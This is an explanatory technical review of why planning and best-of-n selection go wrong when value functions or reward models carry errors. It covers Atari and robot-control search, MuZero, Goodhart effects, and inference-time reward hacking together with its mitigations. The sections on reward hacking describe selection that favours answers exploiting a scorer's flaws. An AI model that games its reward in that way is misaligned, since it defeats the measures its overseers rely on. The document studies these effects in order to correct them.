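In many games this search lowered the agent's score, sometimes to the level of random play. For example, in one frame of Breakout, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left, as the agent's own values indicate. But after one step of simulation, the state reached by moving left has the lowest value of the four, so the search moves right. Hallak and colleagues explain that the low value is accurate, because the agent is about to lose. The network overrates the other three states, which training rarely covered.

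The one-step search chose the same action as the agent in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Choosing actions at random would have produced more agreement, 25% with Breakout's four actions and 5.6% with Frostbite's 18. The search was in effect avoiding the actions whose values the agent had learned best. The Bellman error also fits this explanation. This error, the gap between an action's value and the value found by looking one step further ahead, was 1.5 times lower for the agent's chosen action than for the others in Breakout and two times lower in Frostbite.

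### How the bias grows with depth

Hallak and colleagues derive how much this favours unfamiliar actions. With $A$ actions at every node and a search of depth $d$, the tree has $A^d$ leaves. Of these, $A^{d-1}$ follow the agent's usual first action and $A^d - A^{d-1}$ follow the other actions. The derivation assumes that

- value errors are independent and normal with mean zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ after the usual action and a larger $\sigma_e$ after the others;
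- within each of the two groups, all leaves are equally good and all paths collect the same reward.

Let $m(n)$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the quantity behind the optimizer's curse. The search then overrates the usual action by $\gamma^d \sigma_o\, m(A^{d-1})$ on average, and the best-looking alternative by $\gamma^d \sigma_e\, m(A^d - A^{d-1})$. Leaving out the discount, the difference is the bias gap:

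$$B = \sigma_e\, m(A^d - A^{d-1}) - \sigma_o\, m(A^{d-1}).$$

For large $n$, $m(n)$ is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n} - \tfrac12$. Since $\ln A^d = d \ln A$, this gives

$$B \approx \sqrt{2\ln A}\,\bigl(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\bigr) - \tfrac12(\sigma_e - \sigma_o).$$

The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth, but the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so the gap grows with $\sqrt{d \ln A}$. The table shows an example with three actions, $\sigma_o = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 4$.

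| Depth | Leaves after the usual action | Leaves after the others | Excess, usual action | Excess, others | Bias gap | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | not valid |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 27 | 54 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 7.8 |

Suppose the usual action has a true value of 10 and the others have a true value of 8. At depth 2, without discounting, the search gives them average scores of about 10.8 and 13.1 and usually picks one of the others. Subtracting the bias gap of 4.2 from the others' scores lowers their average to 8.8 and restores the true difference of 2.

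The discount eventually shrinks the effect because $\gamma^d$ falls faster than $\sqrt{d}$ rises, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ this happens only beyond a depth of about 50. The bias gap alone does not explain why plain search did worst at depth 1 in the Atari tests, since the gap is smallest there. A deeper search collects more of the exact rewards, which probably helped, but the derivation assumes these rewards are the same along every path in a group. Real value errors are also likely to be correlated between similar states, so the gap should grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

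### Penalising unfamiliar actions

The corrected search, called BCTS, subtracts $\gamma^d B$ from the score of every first action except the agent's usual one. It estimates the two error levels from the Bellman errors at the root. The search has two values for each action, one from before looking ahead and one from after looking one step ahead. Treating these as two samples of the same quantity gives an estimated variance of $\delta^2/2$, where $\delta$ is their difference. BCTS uses the estimate for the usual action to get $\sigma_o$ and the average over the other actions to get $\sigma_e$.

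BCTS scored higher than the original agents in all the games reported, and its scores rose with depth. At depth 4 it more than doubled the Rainbow score in several games and reached about five times that score in BeamRider. It also beat plain search at every depth except in Asteroids, where plain search was just as useful. Hallak and colleagues leave open why BCTS helps more in some games than in others.

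These gains support penalising unfamiliar actions, but they do not confirm the exact formula or show how large the penalty should be. The researchers multiplied the penalty by a constant and tried several values, but do not report which ones they used. With a constant near zero, BCTS is almost the same as plain search, so a tuned version should rarely do worse.

Another approach is to use search during training, so that the value function learns from the states that search leads to. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN, a simpler agent than Rainbow, this way for two days on each game, without the penalty. Its score rose from 675 at depth 1 to 2,550 at depth 4 in Space Invaders, and from 2,093 to 17,929 in Asteroids, but in Video Pinball it peaked at depth 3. DQN without search completes roughly 30 million frames in two days, while the agent with the deepest search completed only about 1 million.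 In four of five games, that agent still beat the score Rainbow had reached after 30 million frames, but unlike Rainbow it had access to the simulator.

### Adding search to MR.Q

Training with search can still leave a mismatch. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) studies two systems for simulated robot control. TD-MPC2 learns a model and searches with it to choose actions. MR.Q learns a model only to help its networks represent states well, and chooses actions directly with a policy network. The two have similar architectures, so the researchers could add the same search to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2.

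A robot's joint movements are continuous, so the planner can't list every action. Instead, it draws 512 candidate sequences of three actions, 24 of them from the policy network. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the value of its final state, as in the Atari search, and draws new candidates around the best 64. After six rounds it selects one of the high-scoring sequences, carries out its first action and plans again.

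The search covers only three steps because longer sequences are hard to find by sampling. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which one action out of $A$ moves forward and every other action ends in a worthless state. If the search samples $m$ random sequences of length $n$, the chance that at least one of them is correct is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 random samples, the chance of sampling a particular action sequence at least once is 63% for three steps and one in ten million for ten steps. The chance falls this much even with a perfect model and value function, although following the value function would solve the task.

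Adding search lowered MR.Q's score in 16 of 17 tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's score in 11 of 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite but in only one of five from the Gym benchmark. The table shows how search changed each system's score and the average error of its value forecast, which combines three steps of predicted reward with the value of the final state.

| Task | MR.Q: forecast error | MR.Q: change with search | TD-MPC2: forecast error | TD-MPC2: change with search |
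|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker run | 12.5 | −263 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Humanoid stand | 4.0 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Dog stand | 15.5 | −238 | 3.7 | −349 |
| Ant (Gym) | 137 | +166 | 539 | −1,901 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 208 | −8,395 | 60 | +6,502 |

In "walker run", the two systems were about equally accurate, but search hurt one and helped the other. In "humanoid stand", MR.Q's forecasts were ten times as accurate as the other system's, but it still lost most of its score. The two systems also had broadly similar errors in predicting the next state.

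Chang and colleagues trace the difference to how the value function learns. After an action $a$ in state $s$ that yields reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, both systems move the estimate toward

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy network would take next. When the policy network also controls the robot, it tries the actions it overrates, and the results correct the estimates. When search controls the robot, it usually does something else. The training data then contain few examples of $\pi(s')$, but every update relies on its value, so an excessive estimate can persist and spread to earlier states.

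The measurements fit this account. Switching from the policy network to search made MR.Q overestimate values in nearly every task. It overestimated least in Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its values were still much too high in the five tasks where search hurt it.

Using the search's choice in the update would remove the mismatch, but it would require a separate search for each of the 256 examples in a training batch. Hallak and colleagues tried a version on Atari games that needed less computation because it reused values the search had already computed during play. At depth 4, this raised the Space Invaders score from 1,452 to 2,550 but lowered the Asteroids score from 17,929 to 15,434.

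### The minimum of ten value functions

The method that Chang and colleagues propose, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,10\}} Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

It also takes this minimum when scoring the final state of each simulated sequence. By contrast, TD-MPC2 trains five value functions, updates them using the lower estimate from two chosen at random, and averages value estimates during search. The double estimator, described earlier, splits the data to remove upward bias, whereas taking the minimum is meant to give an estimate that is too low.

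Taking the minimum of the ten value functions' estimates penalises a state more when the functions disagree about it. If their errors are independent and normal, the lowest of the ten estimates falls 1.54 standard deviations below the true value on average. This lowers the score by about 0.15 in a familiar state where the standard deviation is 0.1, and by about 6 in an unfamiliar state where it is 4. The minimum does not remove errors that all ten functions share.

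MRS.Q also drops the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions for exploration, gives more weight to predicting when an episode ends, and normalises hidden states as TD-MPC2 does. Chang and colleagues used the same settings for more than 50 tasks and trained each method for a million steps. Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm called TD3, and the other scores are points divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench tests a simulated humanoid robot, with or without movable hands.

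| Method | Searches when acting | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
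| BOOM | yes | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

MRS.Q's clearest gain is on the humanoid with hands, where even the uncorrected search helped MR.Q. On the humanoid without hands, MRS.Q clearly beats MR.Q but performs about as well as TD-MPC2. On Gym, the 95% confidence intervals of MRS.Q and MR.Q overlap (1.46 to 1.60 and 1.41 to 1.52).

On DeepMind Control, the corrected search scored 0.81, below the 0.84 that MR.Q reached without any search. Results varied widely between tasks. MRS.Q did better at making a humanoid walk (833 points against 662) but worse at a hard finger-turning task (757 against 950) and at swinging up a pendulum (577 against 748). Training also takes much longer with search. In a timing test on one task, it took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value functions, and 53 hours for MRS.Q.

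TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM are versions of TD-MPC2 that reduce the mismatch by pulling the policy network toward the actions that search selects. Chang and colleagues argue that this gives the network an unstable target, because the search's choices changed much more during training than the policy network's did. BMPC nevertheless had the best score on DeepMind Control.

To find out which parts of MRS.Q matter, the researchers changed one at a time. The table gives the resulting change in score.

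| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of a random two of the ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Mean instead of minimum during search | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
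| Exploration noise restored | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| MR.Q's original normalisation | −0.28 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The number of value functions matters most, and the benefit levels off at about ten. Averaging during search lowers the scores even when training uses the minimum. For Gym, the paper's per-task results imply that this change lowers the score by 0.72, not 0.33. None of these choices makes much difference on DeepMind Control, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's frequent rewards and fixed-length episodes make overestimation less harmful.

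Using the minimum of ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raised its average score on each of the four benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.11. These gains are much smaller than the difference between MRS.Q and MR.Q with plain search, so taking the minimum does not make every search-based system strong.

### MuZero's model away from its own policy

MuZero learns its model, value function and policy together, and all three are most reliable near the actions it usually takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the rewards that trained agents' models predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. The agents were trained on Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all with deterministic rules.

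The predictions for MuZero's own behaviour were accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer sequences. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training was also poor at evaluating the better policy the same agent learned later, which limits how much planning can improve on current behaviour.

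To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the value function with random rollouts inside the model and made the search treat all actions as equally promising. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the exact rules.

MuZero normally avoids much of this trouble because its selection formula gives a larger bonus to moves to which the policy network assigns a higher probability. This keeps the search near familiar actions, and in Cart Pole it reduced the model's errors along the simulated paths. With this guidance, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout, at least when random rollouts replaced the value function.

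The value function needs the same protection. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which expands actions in a fixed order regardless of the policy network and then picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, but choosing the action with the highest value was still much worse than following the policy network without search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that unlikely actions tend to have larger value errors.

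Averaging also gives the search some protection against value errors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* found that in Go, the model's values are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors partly cancel when the search averages over many nodes. In Pong, the errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging helps little. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search ran thousands of simulations.

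### Value error or compounding model error

Many researchers blame such failures mainly on compounding transition error, where each predicted state starts from the mistakes in the previous one. Theory gives some support. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, study models that predict a compressed representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. For a plan of $T$ steps in a deterministic world, they prove that the loss from planning with such a model is at most

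$$2Tc\sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ measures the model's training error and $c$ is a constant. Doubling the length of the plan doubles this limit, but the actual loss may be much smaller. The planner in this theory also aims for a given goal state and uses no value function, so the result cannot show which of the two errors matters more.

Chang and colleagues argue that overestimated values are the bigger obstacle, but their evidence has two gaps. They measured the model's accuracy along the paths that trained agents follow. As He and colleagues showed for MuZero, a model can be accurate there and much less accurate on the unusual sequences that a search considers. Chang and colleagues' success with the minimum of ten value functions is also ambiguous. The functions are likely to disagree about a state that the model has predicted wrongly, so the minimum may protect against model errors as well as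 overestimated values.

The experiments with exact simulators are easier to interpret because they have no transition error. Hallak and colleagues saw the largest drop after a single simulated step, so value error is enough to make search harmful. The experiment by He and colleagues without a value function shows that transition error is enough too.

Hamrick and colleagues compared search using a learned model with search using the exact simulator in a simplified version of Pac-Man, on mazes that the agents had not seen in training. With the learned model, scores began to fall sharply beyond 125 simulations. With the exact simulator, the decline started later, but scores had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations. Transition errors made the decline start much earlier, and value and policy errors limited the search even with the exact simulator.

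Whether value error or transition error matters more probably depends on how far ahead the planner searches. A three-step search takes most of its score from the value function, so value error matters most. A longer search relies more on predicted rewards and states, so transition error can accumulate more. Chang and colleagues tested only three-step searches in their main experiments.

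## Choosing the best of n complete answers

A three-step search takes most of its score from the value function. A search over complete answers takes all of it from the scorer. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the tree has a depth of one: the root is the prompt, and the branches are $n$ finished answers that the program draws independently from a language model, called the base model. The program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. (With a process reward model, it must first combine the step scores into one number.)

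When a program chooses the best of n complete answers, error in the scoring model is usually the only source of optimism. Each extra sample is another chance to draw an answer that the model scores too highly. Luck plays no part, because the program returns the same text that it scored. There is usually no sampling noise either, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time.

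### How far selection moves from the base model

Researchers usually measure the strength of the selection by its KL divergence from the base model,

$$D = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model writes answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the program returns it. The divergence is 0 if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

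For best-of-$n$ there is a simple formula. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1, among the scores of the base model's answers, and suppose that no two answers tie. The winner's percentile is below $u$ only if all $n$ percentiles are, which has probability $u^n$. The winner's percentile therefore has density $nu^{n-1}$, while that of a single draw has density 1, and

$$D = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

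The formula gives a divergence of 1.8 nats for $n=16$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. The gap is large when the base model often gives the same answers. If it writes only two answers, with equal probability, selection can at most return the same one every time. The divergence is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

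Another limit will matter below: selection can make any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base model.

### A checker that passes some wrong answers

Suppose a language model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and an automatic checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, all 100 right ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An answer that passes is therefore right with probability $100/145 \approx 69\%$.

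If a program samples $n$ answers and returns one that passes, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.855^n$. If none passes, all $n$ answers are wrong.

| Samples | At least one answer passes | Returned answer is right | Same, with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 47% | 32% | 34% |
| 16 | 92% | 63% | 81% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 69% | 99.9% |

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one answer passes the checker, but it does not change the probability that a passing answer is correct. To raise the 69% ceiling, the builder has to improve the checker or the base model. For example, cutting the checker's false-pass rate from 5% to 1% raises the ceiling to 92%.

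The ceiling also depends on the difficulty of the problem. With the same checker, it is 95% for a problem that the model solves half of the time and 17% for one that it solves in 1% of attempts. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of both. With one sample per problem, 87% of the answers that pass are right, because few of them belong to the hard problems. With very many samples, every problem gets an answer that passes, but only 56% of those answers are right. The program then solves 56% of the problems, up from 26%, but returns a wrong answer for 44%, up from 4%. An operator who measured the checker's reliability with a few samples per problem would greatly overestimate its reliability with many.

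### Quality plus independent error

Most reward models give a continuous score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of the answer and $X$ is the scorer's error, assumed for now to be independent of $V$. If both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the shrinkage formula from the optimizer's curse implies that, on average, half of a high score is true quality. The top score of $n$ has an expected value of $\sqrt{2}\,m(n)$, where $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The true quality of the winner averages half of that, or $0.71\,m(n)$. This is 29% less than with an error-free scorer at every $n$, but it still increases with $n$.

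Rare but enormous errors have a different effect. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it adds a bonus of at least 100 points to one answer in a thousand, chosen regardless of quality. Suppose also that the bonuses vary so widely that quality hardly affects which of the answers with a bonus wins. The table gives the average true quality of the selected answer.

| Samples | Exact scorer | Normal error | Rare enormous errors |
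|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The faulty scorer does better at first than the one with normal errors. By 10,000 samples, it almost always picks an answer with a bonus, and the entire gain has disappeared.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this contrast. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error is heavy-tailed if

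$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. For a slightly stronger version of this condition, and if the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter than that of $X$, they show that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

If the scoring error has a heavy tail, an answer with an enormous score is no better, on average, than a random one, because the score most likely comes from a huge error and ordinary quality. If the error has a very light tail, as a normal error does, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold $t$ grows without bound as $t$ rises. When quality and error are both normally distributed, for example, a very high score most likely comes from a mixture of high quality and large error.

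The theorems concern all answers that score above a threshold, but they also apply to best-of-$n$. Given the second-highest of the $n$ scores, the winner is a random answer that scored above it. The second-highest score is therefore the threshold, and it rises with $n$.

### When true quality falls

Heavy-tailed error can therefore make the quality of the chosen answer rise as n grows and then fall back to where it began. Quality can fall below that level only if the error depends on the answer's quality. When the error is independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above a given threshold, whatever the shape of the error, so the answers that clear the threshold are at least as good on average as a random draw.

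Dependence between error and quality can also cancel the gain, even without heavy tails. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Scores are exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and the rest carry normal noise with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But above a high enough score threshold, nearly all the answers are mediocre ones with a large positive error, so expected quality falls back to the average.

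The chosen answer is worse than the average answer if the scorer rewards something that makes answers worse. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, so it learned to reward length. A program that picks from thousands of answers can choose one far longer than any in that data, where the extra length makes it worse.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence is the more likely cause in practice. They examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed, for example on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. This makes heavy-tailed errors less likely, although a sample of that size provides little evidence about the most extreme answers.

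### The early measurement of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

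The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-$n$ was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how soon it gives way to decline. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were four times $\beta$, for instance, the peak would be at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, and quality would return to the base model's level at $d = 4$, or about 24 million samples. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, a builder can draw two or three times as many samples as the peak requires without losing much.

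Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested how well it predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger base model started from a higher score and gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

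Normally distributed, independent error would explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their design also leaves out the error that arises when human labellers prefer an answer that only looks good, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

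How the peak depends on the amount of training data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. They treat the qualities of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ training comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no selection rule can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

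where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, stronger selection has nothing left to gain from the data. Since $K$ is about $\log n - 1$ for best-of-$n$, a sensible $n$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As the number of training comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain followed a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A line in $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of slow growth. A line in $M$ fitted badly (0.571).

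### Inference-time reward hacking

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as what happens when, beyond some setting of the selection method, the true reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. That setting is the hacking threshold, which for best-of-$n$ is the value of $n$ at which the true reward peaks.

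Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$ of the proxy score. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the density $nu^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$, so the outcome depends on the quality of the highest-scoring answers. Suppose quality equals the percentile up to 0.95, but the top 5% of answers have quality 0 because they exploit some weakness in the scorer. Then the expected quality is $f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$. It is 0.45 for a single sample and peaks at 0.62 for the best of 4. It falls to 0.39 for the best of 16, which is worse than a single sample, and to 0.04 for the best of 64.

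To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues set the derivative of $f$ to zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. It requires a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores could come from a judge that needs too many resources to run on every sample.

The paper's further claim, that $f$ has at most one peak or trough for any bounded, non-negative true reward, is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 99th percentiles and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The selected answer's average quality is then 0.93 at $n=6$, 0.06 at $n=500$ and 0.99 at $n=50{,}000$. The claim does hold if $q$ rises and then falls only once. Otherwise, a builder who finds one peak can't rule out a higher one.

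Tuning $n$ is the simplest remedy. Another is soft best-of-$n$, which keeps all $n$ answers in play and returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is its proxy score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-$n$. Khalaf and colleagues add a third method, Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random before picking the best. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest divergence that could achieve the same average proxy score.

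A first test used 60,000 generated answers to a single summarization prompt, with the proxy deliberately made wrong only for the answers it scored highest. Even when it was wrong for just the top 5%, soft best-of-$n$ with a tuned $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$ when both used about 50 or more samples.

A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with 25% label noise in some runs. Where quality rose and then fell as $n$ grew, tuning $n$ found the peak, and tuning $\lambda$ kept quality there at larger $n$. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, and the true scores were needed to discover that the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

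### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

Tuning finds the best $n$, but another way of choosing among the same samples might do better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this question with two quantities. The first is the scorer's root mean squared error $\varepsilon$, averaged over the base model's answers. The second is coverage. Let $\pi^*$ be some better way of answering, which serves as the standard of comparison. Its coverage coefficient is

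$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is large if the base model rarely writes the answers that $\pi^*$ favours. For a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, let $\pi^*$ be the base model restricted to its right answers. Each of those becomes ten times as likely, so $C = 10$. The theory needs $C$ to be reasonably small, since no selection rule can return an answer that the base model never writes.

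Define the loss as the expected true reward of $\pi^*$ minus that of the selected answer. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-$n$ loses at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the risk that the samples contain no answer as good as those of $\pi^*$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second term comes from the scorer's error. Selection makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the mean error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$.

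The second term is needed because a scorer with a small average error can still badly overrate rare answers. For any given $n$, the scorer could be exact except on a fraction $1/n$ of the base model's answers, which it overrates by $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Its average squared error is still $\varepsilon^2$, but the $n$ samples contain at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time.

Setting the two terms equal gives the best choice of $n$, about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and a loss of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that every selection method must lose at least about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in the worst case. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best $n$ is about 100 and the loss is about 0.1, while the lower bound is about 0.03. The exact values depend on constants omitted here. Both the loss and the lower bound shrink as the scorer improves, but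 the bound shrinks faster. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is about seven times the bound, up from about three times with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Best-of-$n$ does reach the limit, up to a logarithm, when the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ is small for every answer and not just on average. Problems whose answers are either right or wrong meet this stricter condition whenever $C$ is small. In the example with a 10% solve rate, the ratio is exactly 10 for every right answer.

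### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, to reach the limit in general. It uses rejection sampling, which accepts each random draw with a chosen probability. A parameter $\beta$ sets how close the result stays to the base model.

1. Draw $n$ answers and score them. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{0, (r_i - \lambda)/\beta\}$ over these answers is 1.
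2. Go through $n$ draws one at a time. Reject any answer that scores below $\lambda$, and accept one with a higher score $r$ with probability $(r - \lambda)/(R - \lambda)$, where $R$ is the highest possible score.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.02$. The cutoff is then 0.8. The algorithm accepts an answer scoring 0.9 with probability 0.5, and about one draw in ten overall. No answer becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base model, and this cap depends on $\beta$ rather than $n$.

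Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. With 10,000 samples, best-of-$n$ returns such an answer 63% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism returns one at most about 0.1% of the time, however large $n$ is, because extra samples only raise the chance that it finds an answer to accept.

Its loss, again without constants, is at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

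Increasing $\beta$ lets in fewer of the scorer's errors but gives up more good answers. Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ reduces the bound to about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the general limit. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $n$. Performance can still fall as $n$ grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level. The builder has to tune $\beta$ because $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are normally unknown.

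Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU test, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives each method's percentage change in accuracy with 8,192 samples, relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-n | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimism |
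|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
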